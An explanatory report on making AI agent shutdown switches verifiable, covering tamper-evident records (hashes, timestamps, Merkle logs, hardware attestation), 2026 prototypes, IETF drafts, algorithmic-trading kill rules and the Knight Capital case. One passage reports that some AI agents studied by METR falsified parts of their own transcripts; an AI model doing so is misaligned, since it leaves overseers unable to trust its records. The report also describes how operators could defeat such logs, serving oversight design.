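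Twenty-five hours of recording is enough for most aviation accidents because people usually notice them at once. It would be far too short for AI agents. Anthropic's fourth security incident happened in January 2026 and came to light only in September. AI operators should therefore base how long they keep logs on how long harm could go unnoticed, and should suspend automatic deletion as soon as anyone suspects an incident.

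After a major US accident, the NTSB takes the recorders and reads them in its own laboratory. The law forbids it to publish the voice recording, but it can release a transcript of the relevant parts. People suing over an accident can obtain the recording only if a judge decides they could not get a fair trial without it, and the judge must then restrict who hears it. The FAA does not use voice recordings to fine pilots or take away their licenses. Many recorders also have an erase button that works once the airplane is parked. These privacy protections make it easier for pilots to accept being recorded at work, but the erase button also lets a crew destroy evidence.

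A company under investigation can help the NTSB but does not control what the NTSB publishes. In June 2024, Boeing told reporters which workers it believed had closed the plug. The NTSB had not approved this, so it stopped giving Boeing access to new investigative information. A Boeing executive later agreed that the interviews did not identify who had closed the plug. METR had far less power over the AI companies it reviewed in 2026 than the NTSB had over Boeing.

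*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues) proposes flight recorders for highly automated systems. It stresses that investigators also need witnesses and physical evidence, and that at the time of writing AI had neither a standard recorder nor an established way of investigating accidents. Some of the AI agents that METR studied had falsified passages in their own transcripts, whereas a faulty aircraft sensor has no motive to mislead. An AI recorder should therefore collect evidence from outside the agent, such as a bank's record of each payment the agent makes.

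### Maintenance that changes the design

Airlines and AI firms both make changes often, and an airliner may get several new maintenance entries in a day. But a mechanic usually restores the airplane to its approved design, so she can compare her work with a drawing. An engineer who releases new software for an AI service may be changing the design, and may therefore have no approved version to compare it with.

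Changes to an aircraft's approved design need approval and take longer than changes to an AI model, although MCAS shows that the approval process can fail. An airline would not expect its engines to be replaced overnight without its consent, but a firm that rents its model from a developer may have little say in when the model changes, as Notion's customers learned when Anthropic withdrew Fable.

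*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends aviation software as a model for AI developers. The main standard for aviation software, DO-178C, requires documentation throughout the software's life, so that a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The paper argues that such rules have helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. That seems plausible for flight-control software that changes every few years, but a language model could not meet the standard in the same way, because nobody wrote a requirement for each of its billions of weights.

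The shutdown switch is a better candidate because it is ordinary software with a short list of requirements, and engineers can trace each of them to code and a test. They would still have to repeat some tests whenever the model or its tools changed, since a new tool could give the agent a way around a switch whose code had not changed. Falco and colleagues note that even improvements based on recorder data need fresh verification.

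The signed maintenance release may be the easiest aviation practice to copy. Under such a rule, the engineer who opened the new region on April 10 would have had to sign that the switch reached it, and a colleague would have had to check before the agent could make payments there. The colleague should check by stopping a copy of the agent in the new region, because if she only confirmed that the engineer had signed, she could make the same mistake as Boeing's inspector. A firm with dozens of software releases a week could require signatures only for changes that might affect the switch.

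## How a record is sealed, dated and tied to the running system

A signed release dated April 10 helps an investigator only if she can tell that nobody at the firm wrote it on April 21. She can't tell from the signature alone, because the firm can put any date on what it signs. To make a record that it can't quietly rewrite, the firm has to give something to outsiders on the day itself, which it can do without letting them read the record.

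Suppose the invoice firm holds its monthly drill on April 1. The duty manager orders a stop at 10:00, the last outside action by any copy of the agent comes 4 minutes 10 seconds later, and the firm has a two-page report by 11:00.

### From two pages to 32 bytes

The firm first computes a hash of the report. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. If someone later changes "4 minutes 10 seconds" to "3 minutes 10 seconds", the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The firm can therefore give out the hash and keep the report private for now.

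A plain hash would reveal the contents of a predictable report, though. A competitor who knew the layout could fill in every time from one second to ten minutes, hash all 600 versions, and look for a match. So the firm adds 32 random bytes to the file before hashing it, and the competitor would have to guess those too. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, similarly warns that hashing an easily guessed field in a record of AI decisions does not keep it confidential. The firm should also use a new random value each time. If it hashed "passed" with the same random value every month, an outsider could spot the month in which the result changed.

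The firm has to keep the random value and the exact file. Opening the report in a newer word processor and saving it again will probably change the hash, even if the text stays the same.

The duty manager then signs the hash with a private key that only she should have, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The certifier who watched the drill also signs. Anyone who checks the signatures later must get the public keys from an independent source, because a forger could sign with his own private key and attach the matching public key.

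### Dating the report from both sides

Next the firm puts the report's hash and the two signatures in a small file, hashes that file, and sends the result to a timestamping authority, an outside organization that signs statements about when it received a hash. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out the standard procedure in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. The authority receives only the hash, and may check its length but not otherwise examine it. It returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a serial number that it never reuses. The time is in Coordinated Universal Time, which avoids the doubt about time zones that surrounded Anthropic's status notice in June. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better.

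The token doesn't name the firm, which is one reason to sign the report before having it dated. Signing first also protects the signature if the key is later stolen. Suppose a thief copies the duty manager's key on April 15 and the firm cancels the key the next day. From then on, any signature made with it that the authority hasn't dated is suspect, since the thief could have typed an earlier date. The April 1 signature can still be trusted because the authority dated it two weeks before the theft.

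If a thief stole the authority's own key, nobody could rely on any token signed with it, including the genuine ones. Adams and colleagues suggest getting a second token from a different authority. They also want old tokens timestamped again from time to time, because signing keys have a limited life. A firm that expects lawsuits ten years from now has to plan for these renewals.

A timestamp proves only that the report existed by a certain time. The firm could take a report of a successful drill from the previous November, change the date to April 1, and get a genuine token on April 1. The report must therefore contain something nobody could have known in November, such as a number from a public randomness beacon. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one that publishes a new random number every minute. If the report contains the number from 9:59 and the token reads 11:10,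 somebody produced that version of the report within those 71 minutes.

That still dates only the file, because the firm could paste the 9:59 number into November's results. The number has to be part of the drill itself. The certifier could put it in the reference line of her one-cent test payments when she queues them. The bank would then hold a record, outside the firm's control, of payments that nobody could have ordered before 9:59.

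Some designers overlook the risk that a firm will present an old drill as a new one. AILEX's *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (2026), a draft standard for records of AI decisions, says outside timestamps prevent both backdating and forward-dating. These timestamps do expose an entry dated later than its own timestamp, but they don't show that a drill is older than the firm claims.

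### One entry among a million

The firm holds the token and could throw it away if the report became embarrassing. The firm therefore also enters the hash in a public log that other people can copy, which makes the report's existence hard to deny.

The best-known model is Certificate Transparency, which keeps public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. A site's owner can search the logs for certificates issued in the site's name by mistake or fraud. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

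Such a log can grow very large, and an investigator shouldn't have to download all of it to check one entry. The log's operator therefore arranges the entries in a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash is left, called the root. The operator then signs and publishes the root, which would change if any entry were changed.

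Laurie and colleagues give the example of a log with seven entries. Suppose the firm's report is entry 4. The operator sends the investigator the hash of entry 3, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 7. She hashes entry 4 herself and combines the result with each of these in turn. If the final hash matches the published root, entry 4 is in the log.

Each additional hash doubles the number of entries the proof can cover, so a proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂(n) hashes, rounded up. For 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, that is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total.

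The same tree lets people check that the operator has only added to the log. Someone who saved the root in April can ask in June for a proof that the June log begins with exactly the entries it had in April. For a log of about a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes. An operator who had removed the firm's April 1 entry could not produce the proof.

But the operator could keep two versions of the log and show the firm one and the investigator the other. Each version would pass every check on its own. Laurie and colleagues accept that their checks do not prevent this, so users still have to trust the operator. To guard against it, outsiders can compare the roots they have received, or the operator can publish the root somewhere difficult to alter. In 1995 Surety, a company that sells timestamps, began printing a hash in the classified pages of the *New York Times*, so that it could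 not change its past records undetected without finding and replacing the newspapers.

### Depositing the report and opening it later

Nobody can turn a hash back into a report, so if the firm deletes its copy after the damage on April 20, the investigator can establish only that a document existed on April 1, not what it said. The firm therefore has to deposit the full report and its random value with someone else on April 1, such as the certifier or a law firm. This custodian should compute the hash on arrival and sign for it, since otherwise the firm could deposit something other than the report. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a similar role for an independent "evidence custodian" with whom companies would register records of their agents' actions.

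A firm that doesn't want the custodian to read the report can encrypt it and leave the key with another party. AILEX's draft combines encryption with gradual deletion. At first the company keeps the full content in encrypted form. Later it deletes the original but leaves a recovery key with a custodian, who can restore the content from encrypted backups. Finally the company destroys the key, and only the hashes remain. The company must pause this process if it expects a lawsuit or there is an investigation. Gradual deletion suits law offices, for which AILEX wrote much of the draft, because they must protect clients' secrets. For a shutdown report the last stage is dangerous, since people sometimes discover harm from an AI system only months afterwards. An investigator could then use the hashes to check a copy she was given, but could not recover the report if everyone claimed to have lost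 it.

On April 21 she asks the custodian for the April 1 report and computes its hash. She checks the duty manager's and the certifier's signatures on the hash. She compares the file that contains the signatures with the token and the log entry, and checks the log's proof against a root that someone outside the firm had saved. A computer does these checks in well under a second. If the hash doesn't match, she has the wrong file or an altered one. If everything matches, she has the same report that the firm had at 11:10 on April 1.

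### Ten sealed reports

None of this stops the firm from sealing ten reports and revealing the best one. Suppose the switch fails four times out of five. In ten private drills, the firm has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of passing at least once. It can then hand over a passing report with a genuine signature, token and log entry, and the investigator won't know about the other nine drills. The firm could even seal two reports of the same drill, one recording a pass and the other a failure, and choose which to reveal after seeing the other side's evidence.

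Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative AI test results. Sealing the records does not change this by itself, because a failed drill and a successful one look the same in the log.

The firm can fix this by committing to a schedule in advance. For example, on March 1 it could publish a statement that it will hold one drill a month from April to August, numbered 1 to 5. The statement also defines a pass. Each drill gets exactly one entry in a named log within 24 hours, under the firm's name and with the certifier's signature. A cancelled drill also gets an entry, with the reason. If the log contains entries 1, 2 and 4, anyone can see that entry 3 is missing without reading the reports. Under the certificate, a missing entry should count as a failed drill.

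This also works for unannounced drills. The certifier picks the dates, seals the list on March 1, and reveals it in September, so she can't later claim she meant to come on a better day.

Medical researchers have used a similar remedy since 2005, when leading journals stopped accepting clinical trials unless researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. Many researchers still failed to report results, or reported different outcomes from the ones they had registered. Editors could have caught the substitutions by checking the registry, but often didn't. Gaps in a numbered series likewise help only if someone has the job of looking for them.

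Under the schedule, the firm can still rehearse in private on March 31 and repair whatever fails before drill 1. It should therefore also seal its rehearsal findings, which are like the as-found values in nuclear test records.

For individual decisions, AILEX's draft requires every recorded attempt to have exactly one outcome, so the number of attempts must equal the combined number of successes, refusals and errors. Applied to a shutdown switch, the rule would require one result for each shutdown order. If an employee deleted a failed result, the totals would no longer match unless he also deleted the order. AILEX concedes that someone who can write to the record could also balance the totals with invented errors. The count excludes entries that record a human override, so an employee could omit one without affecting the totals.

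Serial numbers help reveal deletions, but only after an outsider has dated the entries. Companies usually timestamp a busy log in batches. AILEX's three levels of strictness require no outside timestamp, a daily one, or an hourly one. If an agent does damage at 10 a.m. and the company timestamps its log at midnight, employees have 14 hours to rewrite the day's entries.

### Which software wrote the record

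A seal protects a false report as well as a true one, and it would have protected the false report of TEPCO's leak test. The problem is worse for AI systems because the software that writes the record may itself be under suspicion, so that "the witness is also the suspect" (Sokolov, 2026, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*). The operator could swap the model or disable a safety filter, and the software would still produce well-formed, correctly signed records.

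Someone other than the agent can write the log. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) proposes that the platform running the log sign each entry with a key the agent doesn't control. That would stop an agent from forging entries about itself, but if the firm runs the platform, it can still forge them.

Hardware attestation helps with a narrower matter, namely which software was on the machine. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip with a set of protected registers. As the machine starts, it hashes each program before running it and passes the hash to the chip. The chip then updates a register:

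new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

Software cannot set the register to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every program that loaded and the order in which they loaded. To check the machine, an inspector sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with its register values and returns the signed reply, called a quote. The inspector then compares the register values with those expected for the approved software. Because the quote includes the random number, it cannot be older than the request, and the operator cannot replay an earlier one.

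Sokolov added a hash of the agent's reported result to the quote, which ties that result to that machine at about that time. He tested this on a workstation with a simulated TPM, a made-up record of an agent's action and a stand-in for the model's hash. The check succeeded when nothing had been altered. When he changed the stand-in to mimic a swapped model, the signature was still valid but the registers no longer matched. The check also failed when he used an old quote with a new random number, and when he paired a forged result with a genuine quote. These tests show that the procedure works as designed, but, as Sokolov acknowledges, they provide no evidence about the security of a real chip, and he did not measure a real model.

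For a shutdown record, the machine should measure the switch's software and settings as well as the model. The firm could attach a quote to the April 1 drill report and collect another every day. If the quote from April 20 matched, the investigator would know the switch's software had not changed since the drill, and the drill would be decent evidence that the switch would have worked on April 20. If it didn't match, she would need the machine's own list of what it had loaded, because a register contains only one combined value. She could check the list by recomputing the register's value from it.

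### What the chip cannot settle

In the April case, attestation quotes from East and West would have matched, but the damage came from a new region where nobody had thought to request one. Attestation covers only enrolled machines, so the bank or the login service should refuse payments from any machine without a recent quote. That rule would have kept copies in the new region from paying anyone until an engineer enrolled them.

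The chip also does not check what the software receives from outside. If someone unplugs the monitor that counts payments, approved software will record zero payments, and the quote will still be valid. The registers mostly reflect what the machine loaded at startup, so an attacker who later takes over an approved program through a flaw may leave them unchanged.

The operator may also be able to steal the chip's key. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which an operator with its own data center has. With the key, the operator could sign quotes for software it wasn't running. An operator that rents its machines would need the cloud provider's help, so its quotes deserve somewhat more trust.

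Finally, somebody has to vouch for the chip and decide which register values are acceptable. The chip maker vouches for the chip, and Sokolov grants that attestation moves the need for trust to the maker and to whoever checks the quotes. If the firm supplies the list of acceptable values, it can include a broken release, so the certifier should keep the list and add a release only after seeing the switch work with it.

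### Three designs from 2026

Beshane's RuntimeGuard-AI V2 is a working prototype that checks each request to an AI system against a written policy, records whether the policy allowed the request, and returns a signed receipt with a serial number. It replaces an earlier version whose released prototype did not reproduce the performance Beshane had published.

The design turns on when the software may truthfully claim that a record exists. If it answers before the record reaches the disk, a crash at that moment erases the evidence of something the agent has already been allowed to do. Crashes are especially likely during an incident. The operator can choose whether to wait for the disk, and each receipt states whether the software waited. Beshane measured the cost on one Apple computer:

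| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Record without waiting for the disk | About 27,200 requests a second; typical delay 0.14 milliseconds |
| Record and wait for the disk | About 240 requests a second; typical delay 16 milliseconds |
| Seal a batch of 100,000 records | 97 milliseconds |
| Verify one record's place in the batch | 0.004 milliseconds |
| Reload and check 100,000 records after a restart | About 1 second |

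Waiting for the disk makes the system more than a hundred times slower, and adding parallel workers doesn't help, because the records have to be added one at a time to keep their numbering. The system would still easily be fast enough for a firm's payments. The invoice firm's 340 copies, each making one payment a minute, produce fewer than six requests a second.

After a restart, the software rejects a log with a gap in its numbering. But a person with full control of the computer could replace the program, the keys and the log together, or restore an older, internally valid copy of the whole log. The main protection is receipts held by other people. For example, a supplier with a receipt for entry 5,000 can demand the matching record from a firm whose log now ends at 4,800. Beshane tested only one simple policy on one machine.

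*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a system, still under construction, that would sit between an agent and its tools and compare every request with a signed mandate. The mandate lists what the agent may do, within what limits and until when. The invoice firm's mandate might allow payments to known suppliers up to a daily total and require a person to confirm anything larger. The system would permit the request, refuse it, or pass it to a person, and log the decision. Each log entry would include a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry would break the chain from there on. Outside timestamps would record the chain's state at intervals, eventually using a type that EU law gives special weight. Racioppi admits that an operator could suppress entries before the next timestamp, and suggests shorter intervals or a second signer.

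Mandato would come closest to recording a shutdown. If the duty manager withdrew the mandate at 10:00, the system would log the withdrawal and then refuse the agent's requests. An investigator could find the last request it permitted and calculate how long the stop took. The system would also refuse requests if it had not received a recent update on withdrawals. However, it could stop only actions that pass through it. There are no measurements yet, only targets that Racioppi has published, such as a log entry for every request even when parts of the system crash.

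| Design | How far it has got | What it records | Does it record the state of the stop mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 (Beshane) | Built and tested on one computer | Whether a policy allowed each request | No |
| Mandato (Racioppi) | Specified, partly built, not yet measured | Whether the agent had authority for each action, and withdrawals of that authority | Only when somebody uses it |
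| Attestation for agent records (Sokolov) | Small experiment with an imitation chip | An agent's action and the software on its machine | Not in the experiment, though it could measure the switch's software |

All three designs mainly record what an agent did or was allowed to do. A firm could have a flawless record of every payment and still have no evidence that it could have stopped the next one. To use these designs for shutdown, the firm would have to add entries for its drills and changes.

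### Drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force

A common format would spare each investigator from learning each firm's system. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how an organization can enter signed statements in a log that others can check. It became a proposed standard in June 2026 at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The architecture was designed for supply chains, but a drill report is also a signed statement and could be logged the same way.

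The proposals specific to AI are at an earlier stage. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and each version lapses after six months at most. The version of AILEX's draft described here lapsed on August 21, 2026. Emirdag's and Hood's proposals are also individual drafts. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) combines hardware attestation with public logs, so a reader could check where a record came from and that it existed. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) is a draft format for signed records of conversations with agents, including the tools the agents used. Engineers have asked the IETF to set up a working group on auditing agents, according to IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*.

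AILEX's draft covers overrides in the sense of a lawyer approving, changing or rejecting what an AI system has written. It recommends flagging any approval given within ten seconds as possibly careless, but notes that users might wait eleven seconds to avoid the flag. A log entry for one of these decisions is weak evidence that anyone could have used the override on another day.

### What the firm could have sealed in April

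Besides drill reports, the invoice firm should seal a record of every change that might affect the switch. But an engineer in a hurry can forget to write one down, as the workers who opened the door plug at Boeing did. A program can make up for this by taking a snapshot every night. It would copy the list of active regions from the cloud provider, the list of regions that the switch reaches, and the expiry time of the agents' passwords. It would then seal the snapshot, log the hash, and send the full text to the custodian, even when nothing had changed. From March 1 to August 31 that makes 184 numbered entries, whose hashes take up less than six kilobytes.

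In the snapshot from April 10, the cloud provider's list would have contained three regions and the switch's list only two. On April 21 the investigator could get that snapshot and the nine that followed from the custodian, and the firm could not plausibly claim that it had connected the new region before the damage. She would also find that the firm had recorded the gap for ten nights in a row without anyone reading the records. A program that compared the two lists and woke the on-call engineer would have helped the supplier more than the seal.

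## Automated trading: required kill functions and annual certification

Trading firms have long used software that can spend money faster than a person can monitor. These trading algorithms decide what to buy or sell, or how to split up a large order, and send the orders to an exchange automatically. EU and US law both require firms to keep controls over this software and review them every year. EU law also requires a way to cancel orders in an emergency. Under both systems, firms mostly check their own compliance.

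### The European rule

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) has applied to investment firms that trade by algorithm since January 3, 2018. It requires "kill functionality", which means a firm must be able to cancel immediately "any or all of its unexecuted orders" at any or all of the exchanges and other trading venues it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without this information, it could not cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

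Despite its name, this function is closer to an override than to a shutdown. It withdraws orders that are waiting at the exchange, but completed trades stand, and an algorithm that is still running could send new orders. Other articles require the firm to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or a whole trading system without disrupting the market. The firm must test these every year as part of its business continuity arrangements. It must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat, and when the strategy reaches that limit, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

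The regulation covers several fields of the invoice firm's form. Compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. Trading firms must periodically test, outside trading hours, how staff would reach one another in an emergency. However, the only time limit on cancelling orders is "immediately", which a firm and an investigator might well interpret differently.

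For every material change to its trading software, a firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. An investigator looking into the invoice firm's new region would want the same four facts. The trading firm must also compare its own trading logs with the records of exchanges and brokers, in real time where real-time records are available, which makes a false log harder to maintain.

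Each year, the firm's risk managers assess its algorithms, governance and compliance and write a validation report. The internal audit department, if there is one, audits the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies. Article 9, which sets out this assessment, does not require anyone outside the firm to take part. A self-assessment template from AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, has a separate entry for kill functionality. The firm must also test whether its systems and controls, including the kill function, can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. These stress tests must not affect the live system, so they could miss a live server that somebody forgot to connect, as tests on the invoice firm's staging copy would.

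The rule predates the widespread use of AI in trading. In February 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator published a non-binding briefing for national supervisors that covers AI but does not change the regulation's text (ESMA, 2026). According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, ESMA expects firms' self-assessments to explain, article by article, why they comply with the regulation. A firm that uses another company's algorithm must be able to suspend it without that company's consent. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* describes the concern that a series of small changes could add up to an untested material change in an AI model's output. The invoice firm's rule for sorting changes has the same weakness, since twenty ordinary releases could each pass as minor.

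### The American rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and firms had to start complying in July 2011. It requires brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. An automatic block at a capital limit can have much the same effect as a kill switch without waiting for a person to act, though the rule does not prescribe a kill switch by name.

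The firm must review the controls at least once a year under written procedures and keep a record of each review, according to the text on LegalFix. The chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The adopting release, the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), adds that the chief executive must certify that the review took place. DFIN (2026), a compliance software company, still included the certification requirement in its March 2026 guide to the rule.

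A European firm therefore produces a long report that its management approves, while an American chief executive signs a short statement in his or her own name. Signing gives the chief executive a personal reason to ask questions first, but how much the answers help depends on whether the people giving them know where the problems are.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker based in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost over $460 million in one morning. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

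Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange program starting on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. From July 27, Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

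At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began emailing a group of staff messages that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Like the invoice firm's nightly snapshots, the emails recorded the fault before it did any damage, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

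When trading began, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and made 4 million trades, involving more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had not meant to sell. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

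Senior staff saw a large position building at the opening, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account held trades from several sources. Engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

| Safeguard | What Knight had | What was missing |
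|---|---|---|
| Checks on orders | Checks before orders reached SMARS, and a price limit that did not apply to these 212 orders | A comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it |
| Position limit | A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | An automatic block on new orders above a firm-wide limit |
| Monitoring | A screen showing positions, which lagged when trading was heavy | Automatic alerts, and a display of the limits, which staff had to know already |
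| Installing software | A staged rollout over several days | A second person to check each server |
| Incident response | Engineers who looked for the fault | Instructions on when to disconnect |

Knight could evidently stop its router, SMARS, since it eventually did. The SEC criticized the firm for having no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. If the losses had built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited them to roughly $50 million, which suggests how expensive it can be to look for the cause before stopping the system. An AI firm's on-call engineer will also be tempted to look for the cause first, because that feels like progress and a shutdown will annoy people.

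Knight also had an automatic shutdown, but it applied only to certain strategies of one trading group, and only when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. If a customer had asked in July whether Knight had a kill switch, an employee could honestly have said yes.

### The certificate signed in March

Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certification less than five months before the accident. The rule required him to certify that the firm's controls and procedures complied, but the document stated only that Knight had "processes" in place to comply. The SEC found that this was an unintentional drafting error, which he had not noticed, and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements for a report with a similar error, and they too believed that the firm complied.

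Knight may have taken the phrase from a different form, though the SEC did not say where it got the wording. FINRA's *IM-3013. Annual Compliance and Supervision Certification*, a since-replaced interpretation from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, asked chief executives to certify that they had "processes" in place.

The difference matters because a firm can have a process for complying and still not comply. Knight's sentence could have been true on August 1, just as the invoice firm's certificate would have stayed true if it had covered only "all copies in East and West". But the sentence the rule required would have been false, because the SEC found that the controls were inadequate from July 2011 until the accident. The chief executive would probably have signed it anyway, in good faith, and signing it would not have changed how the router behaved.

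The reviews behind the certificate did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In the first, Knight's compliance department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. In later reviews, staff disagreed about whether some of the written procedures told them to evaluate controls or only to confirm that they existed. The firm's description of its controls left out important trading systems. Knight was still adding to the description in March, and the chief executive knew that when he signed the certificate.

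Knight had also had a warning from one of its own drills. In October 2011 it used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The invoice firm should similarly check that a drill has left nothing behind before it lets the agent pay anyone.

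The certificate was still of some use to investigators. The SEC could compare its signed and dated wording with the rule, and the mismatch was itself a violation, whatever had happened inside the router. The documents behind the certificate were probably more useful, because they helped the SEC establish which controls Knight had reviewed, which it had overlooked, and what the chief executive had been told before he signed. A firm that had certified nothing could have claimed afterwards that it had considered all of these controls.

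Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3 percent of what the firm lost on the trades, so it can have added little to the firm's incentive to keep its router working. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to clients, advised other brokers to consider whether their controls were adequate and whether their certifications met the rule, though certifications are much cheaper to fix than controls.

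### What an outside tester would have found

The settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, limited its trading and responded to incidents. Knight paid the consultant but could not dismiss them without written approval from the SEC's staff. The consultant had to send the report to Knight and the SEC at the same time, and could not work for Knight in any other role until two years after the engagement ended. These terms are stricter than California's for AI auditors, who may take a job with a client as soon as the audit ends. Once Knight had made the recommended changes, the consultant had to certify that Knight's controls were reasonably designed, and then review them again within 180 days.

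A consultant with the same terms in March 2012 would probably have found the lasting weaknesses. A request for the procedure for halting SMARS would have revealed that there wasn't one, and a drill would have exposed the confusion over who should disconnect it and when. But the consultant could not have found the missed server, because Knight did not start installing the new code until July 27. The mismatch lasted five days at most, so a yearly inspection on a random date would have had about a 1.4 percent chance of falling within that period. A program that compared the code on all eight servers every night could have caught the mismatch, provided that someone read its warning, unlike the 97 emails that went unread.

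Regulators can also check firms' self-assessments. In the UK, which has kept its own version of the European rule, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed the latest self-assessments, validation reports and supporting documents of ten firms that trade with their own money. It published the results in August 2025 in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*. Hogan Lovells' *FCA publishes observations following a multifirm review of algorithmic trading controls* reports that the assessments had improved since an earlier review in 2018 but still varied significantly in detail. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that some firms had not addressed every element of the rule, more than seven years after it took effect. The law firm Ashurst notes that the FCA counted external audits among the good practices it saw.

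The regulator followed up by asking two firms to attest that they were making progress, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Part of its remedy for weak self-assessment was therefore another signed statement from each firm, although the firms now knew that the regulator was paying attention.

Someone reading a self-assessment can notice that a firm has left out the kill function, but someone has to use the function to find out whether it reaches every server. Trading is unusually well suited to such a test because the exchange keeps its own record of every order and cancellation. A tester could ask the firm to cancel everything at a quiet moment and then compare the exchange's record with the firm's. An AI agent that writes software, sends email and rents servers is harder to test because the records of its activity are spread across many companies,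 and the tester would first have to find out which ones.

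## What AI laws and bills ask for before an incident

US law requires brokers to review their trading controls every year, even if nothing has gone wrong. Most companies that run AI agents have no comparable duty. Neither California's main AI safety law nor the parts of the EU's AI Act that already apply expressly require an off switch or a test of one. Several bills and proposals would change that, but they differ on whether a company must show before an incident that its switch works, who checks, whether anyone keeps a dated record, and who may see that record.

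### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack two days earlier, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. But the draft Lieu posted is timestamped 1:07 p.m. on July 13, a week before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. The drafters can't have had that discovery in mind, and their definitions may not fit it.

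Under the draft, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would issue rules within 90 days of enactment. The largest AI companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model's inference (the computing that produces its answers), cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

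| Item | Figure in the draft |
|---|---|
| Companies | At least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year |
| Systems | Computing power for development that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices |
| Incidents with a minimum harm | Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
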